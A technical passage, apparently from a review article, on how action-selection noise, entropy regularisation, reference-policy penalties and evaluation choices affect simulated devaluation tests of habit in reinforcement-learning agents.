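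When the food becomes harmful, pressing falls only to 50% because the agent can press and then decline to enter the magazine. The value of pressing therefore falls only to zero, the same as the alternative. A harmful outcome worked better in the press-or-wait task because pressing there delivers the outcome directly. *Actions, Policies, Values, and the Basal Ganglia* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) mentions experiments in which real animals also performed the first action of a sequence and left out the second when they did not want the reward. A harmful outcome gives a clearer test only if the counted action commits the agent to receiving it.

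A higher β would therefore make the simulated devaluation effect larger, up to a limit of 50 points. With β = 10 and the same ideal values, pressing would start at 99% and still fall to 50%, so the effect would grow from about 12 points to 49. Keramati and colleagues report that other values of β and the discount factor preserved the basic pattern and changed only the point at which control switched between the two systems. That timing could still matter in a study with only two training lengths. If a different temperature moved the switch from about 100 trials to fewer than 40, both tests would show a habit.

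The model's habit is also temporary. In the test without food, the average reward rate gradually falls, so the model forgoes less reward by stopping to plan. The cached values of the two actions also move closer together. Both changes make planning worthwhile again, and pressing eventually adjusts. Averaging a long test into a single number would mix the habitual period with the goal-directed one.

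### The same test with other selection settings

Later simulations give some idea of how much the pattern depends on the selection rule. Boedecker, Lampe and Riedmiller (2013), in *Modeling effects of intrinsic and extrinsic rewards*, combined features of the two earlier models and replaced softmax with epsilon-greedy selection, using ε = 0.2. Their two systems learn at different speeds and can assign very different values to the actions. With a wide enough gap, an agent using softmax would almost never try an action it had underestimated, so it could not discover its mistake.

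Boedecker and colleagues devalued the food after 20 or 200 episodes and found the familiar result that the model generally adapted quickly after short training and slowly after long training. In the version with two rewarded actions, it switched to the chain immediately even after 240 episodes. This suggests that the pattern doesn't depend on softmax, although they also changed other parts of the model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of softmax. They counted each choice before applying exploration, and they attribute the sharp drop in the two-reward version to this. Had they counted the actions the agent carried out, random selection among three actions would have kept pressing at 6.7% or above.

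Okitsu and Sakai (2026), in *A single reinforcement learning model to unify habit formation and Pavlovian-instrumental interaction*, set β to 150 (a temperature of about 0.007), far above Keramati's β of 1. They too changed the outcome's value from 1 to −1. Their agent is a single system that plans a few steps ahead and uses a cached value for everything beyond. They tested it after 1 to 40 training sessions, and in one version of the test they stopped all learning and compared devalued and non-devalued conditions. The effect of devaluation shrank as training increased, much as in the older models.

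At such a low temperature, even small costs strongly affect the agent's choices. Moving between areas of the simulated chamber costs 0.025. If two actions differ in value by that amount, the odds of choosing the higher-valued one are about 43 to 1 at β = 150, compared with 1.03 to 1 at β = 1. In the press-or-wait task, a planning agent with β = 150 would press for a worthless outcome about three times in ten million choices.

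Okitsu and Sakai varied β in a related simulation, in which a cue that had signalled food made the agent press more for the same food. Low values of β, which correspond to high temperatures, hid this effect by adding random responses, although the agent still tended to press more for that food. The simulation concerned cues, not devaluation, but it shows that a high temperature can hide a real difference in values.

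Reproducing the same pattern with β = 1, β = 150 and ε = 0.2 is good evidence that arbitration, or a gradual shift towards cached values, can produce habits under quite different selection rules, but it provides no evidence that animals choose by any of these rules. Zhang, van Wissen and colleagues (2024), in *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals*, criticise earlier arbitration models for reducing response selection to a softmax function, which they call an "empty" model because it specifies no mental process. Softmax also selects responses in the same way whether habit or planning supplied the values.

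In Zhang and colleagues' alternative, the agent considers one goal at a time, such as food or rest, and adds to its preference for each response until one preference crosses a threshold. A practised response starts closer to the threshold. Devaluing the food makes the agent less likely to consider food, but a strong habit may start so close to the threshold that devaluation has little effect. Much of the randomness now comes from which goal the agent considers. A softmax function sets the probability of considering each goal, so the model still has a parameter that works like an inverse temperature, but it acts earlier in the decision.

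## Entropy bonuses: randomness that training puts into the policy

An entropy bonus rewards an agent during training for acting unpredictably. Programmers add it so that the agent doesn't settle on one action before it has properly tried the others. Because the agent learns to act partly at random, an experimenter who switches off random selection for a devaluation test is testing a different policy from the one that training optimised. In Q-learning, by contrast, setting epsilon to zero leaves the agent with the greedy policy based on its learned values.

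### The objective and its optimum

Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads probability over the actions:

H(π) = −Σ π(a) log π(a)

An agent that always takes the same action has an entropy of 0. With two actions, entropy peaks at about 0.69, when the agent takes each action half the time. For a single choice, the training objective is the average value plus the entropy, weighted by a coefficient α:

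Σ π(a)Q(a) + αH(π)

At the best policy, moving a little probability from one action to another can't raise this total. That requires Q(a) − α log π(a) to be the same for every action, which gives:

π(a) ∝ exp(Q(a)/α)

This is the softmax rule with α as the temperature, but here it is the solution to the training problem and not something a programmer applied to finished values. For the press-or-wait task with α = 0.5, the calculated scores are:

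| Policy | Press rate | Average reward | Reward plus bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before devaluation, optimal | 86% | 0.77 | 0.98 |
| Before devaluation, greedy | 100% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| After devaluation, optimal | 45% | −0.05 | 0.30 |
| After devaluation, greedy | 0% | 0 | 0 |

After devaluation, a perfectly trained agent presses 45% of the time because a press reduces reward only slightly and varied behaviour earns a bonus. The greedy policy earns more reward but scores lower on the objective, which includes the bonus.

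Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, extend the objective to many steps. Their agent also counts the bonuses it expects to earn later, which turns ordinary values into soft values:

Q(s, a) = r + γV(s′)

V(s) = Σ π(a|s)[Q(s, a) − α log π(a|s)]

The optimal policy is again proportional to exp(Q/α), but Q is now a soft value. As a result, the agent prefers states that offer a choice. Suppose that after devaluation the agent can either enter the lever room or leave and get nothing. Inside the room, it can press or wait. With α = 0.5 and no discounting, the room has a soft value of 0.30, although the best reward inside is zero. The agent enters 65% of the time and presses on 29% of all trials.

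Haarnoja and colleagues note that some other methods, including A3C and PPO, use entropy only as a regulariser. Both train a policy network directly, and their entropy bonus makes each choice more random without adding later bonuses to the values. At the same α, an agent trained this way would enter the room 48% of the time and press on about 21% of trials. Neither agent has a habit, and both assign the outcome no value.

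### A fixed coefficient or a target

The effect of a fixed α, like that of any softmax temperature, depends on its ratio to the size of the rewards, as *Policy Optimization Reinforcement Learning with Entropy Regularization* (2019) also notes. Choosing α is hard, according to *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), partly because the rewards grow as the agent improves.

Devaluation changes the ratio in the other direction. In the press-or-wait task, the difference between the two values shrinks from 0.9 to 0.1, and the entropy of the retrained policy rises from 0.41 to 0.69, almost the maximum. The added randomness affects every choice that the outcome used to guide. In a maze that leads to the lever, the retrained agent would take wrong turns about as often as right ones, because no turn leads to a valued outcome.

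Haarnoja and colleagues' soft actor-critic can instead adjust α during training to reach a target entropy. *Regularization of Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms with Automatic Temperature Adjustment* (2023) expresses the requirement as a lower bound on average entropy. Bista explains that α rises when the policy is too deterministic and falls when it is too random.

Suppose the target entropy is 0.41, the entropy of the policy that presses 86% of the time. After devaluation, α has to fall from 0.5 to about 0.056 to keep the entropy at 0.41, and the retrained agent presses 14% of the time instead of the 45% it would if α stayed at 0.5. The devaluation effect grows from 41 percentage points to 72, although the agent has learned the same thing about the outcome.

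The entropy target applies to the average over all the states the agent visits, so devaluing one outcome can change behaviour towards another. For example, an agent might spend half its time at each of two levers, both with a value gap of 0.9, before an experimenter devalues one outcome. With α fixed at 0.5, the retrained agent presses the valued lever 86% of the time and the devalued one 45%. If α is instead adjusted to meet the target, it settles near 0.26 and the rates become 97% and 41%. The agent presses the valued lever more because its choices at the devalued lever supply most of the required randomness. An experimenter who uses the valued lever as a baseline would then measure an effect of 56 percentage points instead of 41.

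An entropy target that is too high can also hide the effect of devaluation completely. *Decoupling regularization from the action space* (2024) warns that the temperature grows without limit if the policy cannot reach the target. With two actions, any target above 0.69 nats is out of reach, and the agent would end up pressing half the time both before and after devaluation.

### Retrained agents and frozen networks

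These press rates describe agents that have finished adapting through further training. If the experimenter freezes the network and only signals the devaluation, the bonus has no further effect, because it is part of the training objective and not of the calculation that produces an action. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) makes the same distinction for language models, where temperature applies when the model generates text and entropy regularisation is part of the training objective.

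The bonus may still have shaped how the frozen network responds to an input that gives the outcome's current worth. If that input varied widely in training and the network learned the optimal policy for each value at α = 0.5, it will press 45% of the time when the input is 0, and this residual pressing comes from the bonus. If the input never varied, training did not teach the network to use it, so the press rate could stay at 86%.

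A planning agent that recomputes its values and applies softmax is a mixed case, because it may keep using the last α from training. With a target entropy of 0.41, it would press 45% of the time right after devaluation, when α is still 0.5, and 14% of the time after further training had lowered α. An experimenter could mistake this decline for a habit wearing off.

### Penalties for departing from a reference policy

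Some methods replace the entropy bonus with a penalty for departing from a reference policy π₀. The penalty is usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two policies match and grows as they separate:

Σ π(a)Q(a) − λ Σ π(a) log[π(a)/π₀(a)]

The same argument as before gives the optimum:

π(a) ∝ π₀(a) exp(Q(a)/λ)

With two actions, the log-odds of pressing are the reference policy's log-odds plus the value gap divided by λ. A uniform reference has log-odds of zero, which gives the same policy as an entropy bonus. These are the calculated press rates with λ = 0.5:

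| Reference policy | Before devaluation | After devaluation | Greedy choice after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presses 50% of the time | 86% | 45% | wait |
| Presses 90% of the time | 98% | 88% | press |
| Presses 10% of the time | 40% | 8% | wait |

All three agents have the same up-to-date values. The 45% in the first row is noise, which greedy selection removes. That agent is nearly indifferent between the actions and earns a bonus for variety, so it leans only slightly towards the better one. The 88% reflects a real bias towards pressing, which greedy selection strengthens.

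If the reference policy comes from the agent's own past behaviour, there is a good case for calling this pull a habit. The agent keeps pressing because it pressed often before, whereas an agent with the same values but a history of waiting presses only 8% of the time. This fits the accounts mentioned earlier in which repetition alone, without stored values, produces a habit.

On a stricter definition, a habit does not depend on the outcome's value at all. This agent doesn't quite qualify, because its pressing falls by 10 points when the outcome becomes worthless, and it would prefer waiting if the outcome were worth less than about −1. But a very strong reference would make the fall too small to detect, so the strict definition separates cases that differ only in degree. The source of the reference seems more important. If a programmer wrote it by hand, the agent has a built-in bias, which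 it would be misleading to call a habit.

### References that the agent learns

Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control*, built an agent that learns its own reference policy. One network, the control policy, chooses the actions. A second, the default policy, serves as the reference. It learns to reproduce the control policy's action probabilities, while noise in its connections keeps it simple. The control policy is trained to maximise reward minus a KL penalty, with a weight of 0.1, for departing from the default policy. This penalty replaces the entropy bonus of the standard algorithm. The paper calls the approach minimum description length control because it favours behaviour that a simple default policy can mostly account for.

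The default policy learned something much like habits. In a navigation task, a cue showed the agent which of two goals to reach, and one goal was correct in 90% of episodes. The intact agent followed the cue, but when Moskovitz and colleagues removed the control network, the agent ignored the cue and went to the more frequent goal. In a gambling task, the intact agent tended to repeat earlier choices whether or not they had been rewarded, as rats do, and a version without the default policy didn't.

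They also trained the agent for 100 to 2,000 trials on a task in which pressing a lever gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.5 and the alternative always gave 0.1. For the next 750 trials, pressing gave no reward. Longer initial training made pressing more persistent, and removing the default policy weakened this effect. The agent kept learning from the new rewards, so the experiment measured how quickly it relearned and was not strictly a devaluation test.

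A simplified calculation shows why more training could have this effect. Suppose the default policy copies the agent's policy exactly after each round of learning. In the press-or-wait task with λ = 0.5, each round before devaluation adds 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 to the log-odds of pressing. Each round afterwards subtracts only 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, so the agent needs 90 rounds to undo the effect of ten earlier rounds. The real default policy is a noisy and imperfect copy, which should limit how strong the preference becomes.

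Han, Doya and colleagues (2024), in *Synergizing habits and goals with variational Bayes*, ran something closer to the classic devaluation test. A simulated robot with a camera learned to leave a T-shaped maze by the left exit, for a reward of 1,000, instead of the right exit, for 500. The model represents what the robot is about to do as an "intention", a probability distribution over four numbers. The habitual intention depends only on what the robot sees and has seen, while the goal-directed intention also depends on an image of the goal. A KL term keeps the two close, so the habitual intention serves as a learned reference. The robot acts on an average of the two, weighted toward the more certain one.

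Han and colleagues tested 50 simulated robots at each of four training lengths (40,000, 80,000, 160,000 and 320,000 steps). They then made the left exit worthless and switched the goal image to the right exit. In the first two trials after the change, robots with 40,000 or 80,000 steps of training shifted significantly to the right exit, while the shift was less obvious after longer training. The habitual intention had become more certain with practice and so had more influence. Learning continued during the two trials, but these lasted at most 120 steps in total, enough for only 24 updates.

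The robots may also have differed in how randomly they moved. Han and colleagues trained them with soft actor-critic and lowered the target entropy from 0 to −4 during training (entropy can be negative when actions are continuous). If the noise were Gaussian, its spread in each of the robot's two directions of movement would shrink to about a seventh. If the schedule followed the number of steps taken, the briefly trained robots were noisier during the test. Their noise also tended to push in the same direction for several steps, which makes it more likely to carry a robot into the wrong arm.

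Noise is unlikely to explain the whole result, because Han and colleagues compared exits just before and just after devaluation and also measured the certainty of the habitual intention inside the network. But the size of the shift at different training lengths may partly reflect the entropy schedule. Testing every robot at the same noise level would show whether it does.

They also followed the robots as they relearned. Longer training delayed the switch to the right exit here too, but for a different reason. The habitual intention became less certain after the change, so the robots relied more on the goal-directed system, which also took longer to adapt. Slow relearning therefore isn't necessarily a sign of habit, even in a model that has a habitual system.

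### Entropy loss during training

Language models often lose most of their randomness during reinforcement learning. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 models on mathematics and programming problems for 2,400 steps without an entropy bonus. On average, 73% of the entropy loss came in the first 200 steps and 94% in the first 800. They show that entropy falls when the actions a model already favours turn out better than average, which was mostly the case throughout training, and that rewarding a rare action raises entropy.

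As with a falling epsilon, copies saved at the start and at step 200 would differ greatly in randomness, but copies saved at steps 800 and 2,400 would be much more alike. The search agent's entropy in *What Broke & Why* (2026) fell more gradually, from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps, so an experimenter should measure the decline in each run.

A fixed bonus is hard to set for these models. Cui and colleagues found that coefficients of 0.0001 and 0.001 had little influence, 0.005 kept entropy stable, and 0.01 made it explode. A KL penalty towards a reference model also kept entropy stable but reduced performance. In *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025), a fixed coefficient worked at first, but entropy began to fluctuate sharply after step 200. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy Regularization*, therefore adjust the coefficient automatically, using a target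 entropy set at a fraction of the model's initial entropy.

Entropy also depends on training settings other than the bonus. PPO-style training limits how far one update can raise or lower an action's probability. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that removing the upper limit raised entropy and removing the lower limit reduced it. Two agents with the same α, or with no bonus, can therefore differ in how randomly they act.

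Average entropy is a poor guide to how random any one decision is. A language model produces text in small units called tokens, and most of them may be nearly certain. If one token in ten were a coin flip and the other nine were certain, the average would be 0.069, about where the search agent ended. A model with low average entropy could therefore still choose at random between pressing and waiting. The average also doesn't reliably track performance. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), one training method drove entropy close to zero early in training, yet its models solved 61% and 71% of the problems on a mathematics benchmark.

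Loss of entropy can also make an agent slow to respond when the experimenter devalues an outcome through further training. GRPO, a common method for language models, samples a group of responses to the same prompt and learns from the differences in their rewards. About 71% of groups of eight will contain at least one wait if the model presses 86% of the time, but only 0.8% will if it presses 99.9% of the time. In the other groups, every response earns the same reward, so the model learns nothing about waiting. It may keep pressing for a long time, even without a reference policy to hold it there, because it rarely waits.

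When a group contains both actions, GRPO divides reward differences by their standard deviation, so a gap of 0.1 counts as much as a gap of 0.9 at the same press rate. Smaller rewards alone therefore wouldn't push the policy towards chance during retraining with GRPO, whereas they would with a fixed α and unscaled rewards.

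## How randomness can look like sensitivity

An agent that relies on cached values can seem to respond to devaluation even though those values are out of date. Its policy may be more random during the test than before it, the experimenter may have counted too few choices, or the agent may have kept learning during the test. Each of these can lower the press rate, and the drop can be mistaken for a sign of goal-directed control.

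### A more random policy at test

If the cached agent's softmax temperature is 0.25 before devaluation and 1 during the test, its press rate in the press-or-wait task falls from 97% to 71%, even though its value gap stays at 0.9. This apparent 26-point effect is about twice the effect that the agent with 40% planning showed at a fixed temperature of 0.5.

The most mundane cause is a mismatch in settings between baseline and test. If an experimenter measures the baseline with greedy choice and then samples at τ = 1 in the test, pressing would fall from 100% to 71%. Taking the baseline from training logs is also risky. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, checked the released code of twelve projects that used ProcGen, a suite of games with automatically generated levels. Eleven tested their agents on new levels, and six of those reported running averages collected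 while the policy was still changing. Such an average doesn't describe any single policy, so it is a poor baseline for a test result.

Numerical precision can also matter. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a change in how a policy is implemented as a separate kind of shift, and gives the example of an agent that chooses from values rounded to a fixed step. If the step were 2, the values of 0.9 for pressing and 0 for waiting would both round to 0, and a softmax agent would press half the time.

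Unfamiliar inputs are harder to rule out, because a devaluation phase often changes what the agent observes. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) trained networks on eight image and text datasets and gave them inputs less and less like the training data. The predictions moved towards a constant, usually close to the best guess a network could make without seeing the input. In the networks they examined, the signal from an unfamiliar input shrank in the later layers, so the output depended mostly on the biases, the fixed terms that each layer adds regardless of the input.

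In a network that chooses actions, shrinking the input's contribution would work like raising the temperature only if the fixed terms favoured no action. Suppose the input adds 4.6 to the log-odds of pressing and the fixed terms add −1. The total of 3.6 gives a press rate of 97%. If the input's contribution shrinks to a tenth, the total falls to −0.54 and the press rate to 37%. The agent now waits more often than it presses, although it has learned nothing about the outcome.

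Kang and colleagues also found exceptions, including deliberately misleading images and noise-speckled photographs of faces, which pushed predictions further from the constant. They left Q-learning and policy-gradient agents for later work.

The measurements on reinforcement learners are mixed. In *Policy Entropy for Out-of-Distribution Classification*, Sedlmeier, Müller and colleagues (2020) trained 40 agents on four levels each of CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent runs right to reach a coin. They kept the eight agents that reached the maximum score and compared their policy entropy on the training levels with their entropy on new ones. For the median agent, a random state from the new levels had higher entropy than a random state from the training levels 63% of the time, where 50% would be chance. The figure ranged from 52% to 76% across the eight agents. Unfamiliar levels tended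 to make the policy more random, but only weakly, and in some agents hardly at all.

In *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (2023), Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues changed the rules or appearance of several environments after training the agent. The policy's entropy was only weakly related to how badly the agent's world model predicted what came next. A policy can also be confidently wrong. In *Rogue-Gym* (2019), an agent that had overfitted to ten levels of a dungeon game gave 85% probability to a move in the wrong direction.

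When an agent is uncertain may matter more than how uncertain it is on average. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained a CoinRun agent with the coin always at the far right, then tested it with the coin elsewhere. The agent could ask for help when its action probabilities showed high uncertainty. It mostly asked at the far wall, where the coin used to be, and rarely when it passed the moved coin. Similarly, in a devaluation test that withholds the outcome, an agent might press confidently at first and become erratic only after a press fails to produce the usual outcome.

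Measuring entropy on two sets of states can help explain why an agent's actions became more random. *Don't Mask the Environment* (2026) measures the entropy of language-model agents both on the states each policy visits and on a fixed set of 200 recorded runs. In a devaluation test, a change in entropy on the recorded states would mean that the network or its sampling settings had changed. If entropy is the same on those states but higher on the ones the agent meets during the test, the difference in states caused the increase. Higher entropy alone doesn't prove that the drop in pressing is spurious, because a planning agent's entropy also rises when devaluation brings the values of its two actions closer together.

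Drift within an episode can cause the same confusion if the experimenter devalues the outcome partway through and compares late choices with early ones. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) describes this problem in programs that detect when an agent's situation has become abnormal. One earlier detector scored 0.90 when comparing later moments with earlier ones, but 0.54, barely above the chance level of 0.5, when comparing them with the same moments of an undisturbed episode. An experimenter can likewise compare each choice after devaluation with the choice at the same time step in a run without devaluation.

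### Few choices and few agents

Even a policy that stays exactly the same produces different counts. Suppose an agent presses with probability 0.8 throughout and the experimenter records 20 choices before devaluation and 20 after. The standard error of the difference is:

√(0.8 × 0.2/20 + 0.8 × 0.2/20) ≈ 0.126

With 20 choices before devaluation and 20 after, the standard error of the difference in choice rates is about 13 percentage points. A gap of at least 25 points in either direction arises by chance about one time in fourteen. The usual normal approximation gives about one in twenty, which is slightly too low because 20 choices can only give rates in steps of 5 points. Half of these chance gaps are drops in the choice rate after devaluation, which look like sensitivity. With 400 choices before and 400 after, the standard error falls to 2.8 points.

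Experiments on people use far fewer choices per person but can test many people. In one test that de Wit and her co-authors ran, 74 people each completed nine trials, three for each stimulus. Machine experiments tend to have the opposite problem of many trials but few agents, since an experimenter can easily run thousands of episodes with one trained agent, while each new agent needs its own training run.

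Running more episodes doesn't make up for testing too few agents. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) compare a single agent to an individual rat, and an algorithm with fixed settings to a subspecies, in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*. Agents from the same algorithm differ because they start with different random weights and have different experiences. If one network's policy happens to flatten on the test inputs, a million episodes will measure that quirk precisely but won't show whether other networks share it.

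Spreading the same number of choices over more agents can give a more precise estimate of an algorithm's average devaluation effect. Suppose the measured effect varies from agent to agent with a standard deviation of 15 points, and each agent presses about 80% of the time. One agent with 1,000 choices before devaluation and 1,000 after gives an estimate with a standard error of about 15 points, nearly all of it from differences between agents. Ten agents with 100 choices each before and 100 after give a standard error of about 5 points.

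Re-testing the same weights is no substitute for independent tests. Keshari compared two network designs on one game, using three random draws of test levels. The p-value for the difference in score on new levels ranged from 0.028 to 0.27 depending on the draw, even though the trained networks were the same. Keshari therefore averaged each network's scores over the three draws rather than counting them as independent tests.

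Researchers usually count agents by seeds, the numbers that start the random number generator for each training run, and recommendations for how many to use vary. Bista calls a result from one seed an anecdote. Sigaud, in *Reliable evaluation in reinforcement learning*, recommends at least 15 where possible, along with Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups different variances. *Position* (2024), a paper on the limits of benchmarking, says that bootstrap confidence intervals need at least 100 seeds for each pairing of algorithm and environment to be trustworthy.

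The last two figures apply to different problems. *Position* is about ranking many algorithms whose scores may be close together, whereas a planning agent and a cached agent can differ by 90 points. The number of agents needed depends on the size of the effect and the spread between agents, as Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) explain in *How Many Random Seeds?*. With a spread of 15 points and long tests, a 95% t-interval around the average effect would extend about 19 points either way with 5 agents, 8 with 15, and 3 with 100. An experimenter would need about 20 agents to have an 80% chance of detecting a true average effect of 10 points.

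An interval for the average also doesn't show what an individual agent will do. An average effect of 20 points could mean that every agent slows down a little, or that one in five stops completely. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) addresses this by reporting, besides intervals for averages, an interval for the probability that a new seed will reach the second phase of the task. Even when all 50 training seeds succeed, that interval runs from 92.9% to 100%. The same method could estimate the probability that a new agent will stop pressing after devaluation.

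None of this corrects an error that all the agents share. If the test code raises every agent's temperature from 0.25 to 1, a hundred agents will show the same false effect as one, and the narrow interval will make it look reliable.

### Learning during the test

A cached agent that keeps learning will eventually respond to devaluation, but only because it learns to do so during the test. As calculated earlier, its value for pressing falls below zero after 22 presses at a learning rate of 0.1. With ε = 0.1, those presses take about 23 steps, after which the agent presses only 5% of the time. Over a 100-step test it would press about 26 times, compared with 95 before devaluation. The apparent effect is 69 percentage points, even though the agent had no sensitivity to devaluation when the test began.

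Under softmax selection the decline is gradual. These are the calculated values for the same learner at τ = 0.25:

| Presses since devaluation | Stored value of pressing | Press rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 97% |
| 5 | 0.49 | 88% |
| 10 | 0.25 | 73% |
| 22 | 0.00 | 50% |
| 50 | −0.09 | 41% |

This agent would learn about the new outcome without exploring, because it prefers pressing. Random selection matters when the agent prefers the alternative. Suppose the alternative to pressing is worth 1 instead of 0. A greedy agent would never press, so its stored value of 0.9 for pressing would never change. A softmax agent at τ = 0.25 would press 40% of the time at first, and these presses would give it the feedback that the test was supposed to withhold. After ten of them, it would press only about 5% of the time.

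Switching off learning in a neural network means freezing its weights for the whole test. Withholding the outcome isn't enough. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent kept learning in test levels where it received no reward information, and it could turn back for a misplaced coin where a standard agent got stuck. Freezing the weights may not be enough either if the network has a memory that carries information from one step to the next, because it can then adapt without changing its weights. In that case, the experimenter has to reset the memory before each scored choice. To check that the weights stayed fixed, the experimenter can give the network the same observations, with the same memory state, before and after the test. The action probabilities should be identical.

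If freezing is impossible, as it is with an animal, the first choices are the most informative, because the agent makes its first choice before it has had any feedback. Only a very small number of choices can be used, though. In the table's example, the press rate would already be below 80% by the tenth choice. A programmer can collect more first choices by restoring the agent from the same saved file 400 times and recording one choice from each copy. This gives the agent's initial press rate to within about a percentage point, although the 400 copies still count as one agent.

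Early choices after devaluation should be compared with early choices before it, because policy entropy can change over an evaluation. In one of Keshari's games, entropy averaged 2.15 over the first 1,024 evaluation states but 1.58 over a sample drawn from the whole evaluation. An experimenter who compared first choices after devaluation with choices from whole episodes before it could mistake this difference in entropy for an effect of devaluation.

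### Why noise cannot reverse a preference

Changing ε or τ can make the action probabilities more or less equal, but it can't reverse their order. Under softmax, the log-odds between any two actions are their difference in value divided by τ. Since τ is always positive, the action with the higher value always has the higher probability. Raising τ brings the log-odds closer to zero, and lowering it moves them further away. As τ approaches zero, choice becomes greedy, and the lower-valued action is almost never chosen even if the difference in value is tiny.

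Epsilon mixes any policy P with uniform choice among K actions:

P′(a) = (1 − ε)P(a) + ε/K

Subtracting the same expression for action b cancels the uniform part:

P′(a) − P′(b) = (1 − ε)(P(a) − P(b))

The difference shrinks but keeps its sign for any ε below 1, and it disappears at ε = 1. This applies to epsilon-greedy selection, where P is 1 for the top action and 0 for the rest, and to an agent that combines epsilon with softmax.

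In a two-action task, a cached agent that prefers pressing will therefore press with probability above 50%, however noisy the test. If the true probability falls below 50%, the agent's ranking of the two actions has changed. In the press-or-wait task at τ = 0.25, a planning agent's press rate falls from 97% to 40%. No change in ε or τ could produce that drop in the cached agent.

An agent's values may have changed even if its preference doesn't reverse. In the earlier case, the planning agent's value gap falls only from 0.9 to 0.5, and at τ = 0.25 its press rate falls to 88%. A cached agent with a gap of 0.9 would press at the same rate if its temperature rose to 0.45. The two agents have identical policies in the test, so no number of choices between these two actions could distinguish them.

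The proof also assumes that noise affects all actions alike. The drift that Kang and colleagues found may not, since it pulls the output towards a fixed guess that can favour one action. Policies penalised for departing from a reference policy have the same problem. For example, suppose a cached agent has a value gap of 0.9 and its reference policy presses 10% of the time. Raising the penalty weight λ from 0.25 to 0.5 cuts the agent's press rate from 80% to 40%, because the policy moves towards the reference, which favours waiting, and not towards an even split.

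The result also doesn't carry over to groups of actions. In a task with one lever and three ways of not pressing it, all worth 0, a cached agent presses 92% of the time at τ = 0.25 and 45% at τ = 1. At τ = 1, not pressing is more common than pressing, although pressing is still more than twice as likely as any other single action. This could easily happen in practice, since Keshari found that ProcGen's 15 actions have only 4 to 11 distinct effects, depending on the game.

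Pooling choices across states can also produce a false reversal. Suppose pressing is better by 0.1 in 60% of the states an agent visits and worse by 1 in the other 40%. Raising the temperature from 0.02 to 0.5 lowers the pooled press rate from about 60% to 38%, because the small preference for pressing weakens at much lower temperatures than the large preference for waiting. The experimenter has to compare how the actions rank within each state.

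Finally, the proof concerns probabilities, and in a small sample an agent may choose its less probable action more often. If noise has lowered a cached agent's press rate to 54.5%, about a quarter of 20-choice tests will contain more waits than presses. To claim a reversal, the experimenter should show that the press rate is reliably below 50%. In a test of 100 choices, that means 41 presses or fewer, which an agent with no preference would produce less than 5% of the time. The planning agent's true rate of 40% is close enough to 50% that the experimenter would need about 160 choices for an 80% chance of detecting the reversal.

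## Greedy or sampled evaluation: what each can detect

Greedy evaluation tests an agent by always taking its highest-ranked action, while sampled evaluation draws each action at random from the agent's policy. Greedy evaluation eliminates presses caused by random action selection, so a planning agent that ranks waiting above pressing never presses. But it shows only which action ranks first, so it can miss a large change in the agent's values that leaves the ranking the same, even though a tiny change can switch the agent's choice if it reverses the ranking.

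These are calculated devaluation effects for four agents in the press-or-wait task, with sampling at τ = 0.5:

| Agent | Value gap before | Value gap after | Greedy effect (points) | Sampled effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 0.9 | −0.1 | 100 | 41 |
| 40% planning | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 | 13 |
| Cached | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Nearly indifferent | 0.02 | −0.02 | 100 | 2 |

The greedy test can't distinguish the 40% planning agent from the cached one, although devaluation cut the 40% planning agent's value gap almost in half. It also gives the nearly indifferent agent the same score as the planning agent.

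A greedy agent's behaviour switches abruptly as the outcome loses value. Each press carries a penalty of 0.1, so a greedy planning agent always presses if the outcome is worth 0.11 and never presses if it is worth 0.09. If the outcome was originally worth 1, an experimenter would measure no effect after removing 89% of its value and the largest possible effect after removing 91%.

Learned values also contain errors, which matter most when the gap is small. Suppose the error in the value gap has a standard deviation of 0.1 across agents. After devaluation the planning agent's true gap is −0.1, so about 16% of these agents would still rank pressing first. Under greedy evaluation they would press every time, just as an agent with a strong habit would. Under sampling at τ = 0.5, most of them would press only slightly more than half the time.

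### Ties

Without the press penalty, pressing and waiting would both have a value of 0 after devaluation. The code has to return one action, and it may return the first in its list. *Learning Generalized Policies Without Supervision Using GNNs* (2022), a paper on automated planning, uses this convention for its greedy policy. A greedy agent would then press on every step if "press" were listed first and never if "wait" were. With softmax sampling, the agent would have a 50% chance of pressing on each step, whatever the order.

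An experimenter can detect an exact tie by reversing the order of the actions and running the greedy test again. Neural networks rarely produce exact ties, though. A network might value pressing at 0.003 and waiting at −0.002. A small approximation error then decides the result, and reversing the order of the actions changes nothing. A press penalty prevents this only if it is large compared with the errors in the learned values.

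### Policy churn and the choice of checkpoint

A greedy result can also depend on exactly when the programmer saved the network. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) compared networks before and after a single gradient update (one adjustment of the weights). In a typical run of DQN on Atari games, the update changed the greedy action in about 10% of states. They asked more than 50 practitioners, including three of DQN's inventors, how many updates a change of that size would take, and the median answer was 1,000.

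Much of this churn doesn't improve the policy. Late in training on Pong, when the agent's score had stopped changing, each update still changed the greedy action in about 5% of states. The score can stay the same because different actions often lead to the same result. Schaul and colleagues think churn most likely comes from combining noisy updates with a deep network, in which one update can affect the values in every state.

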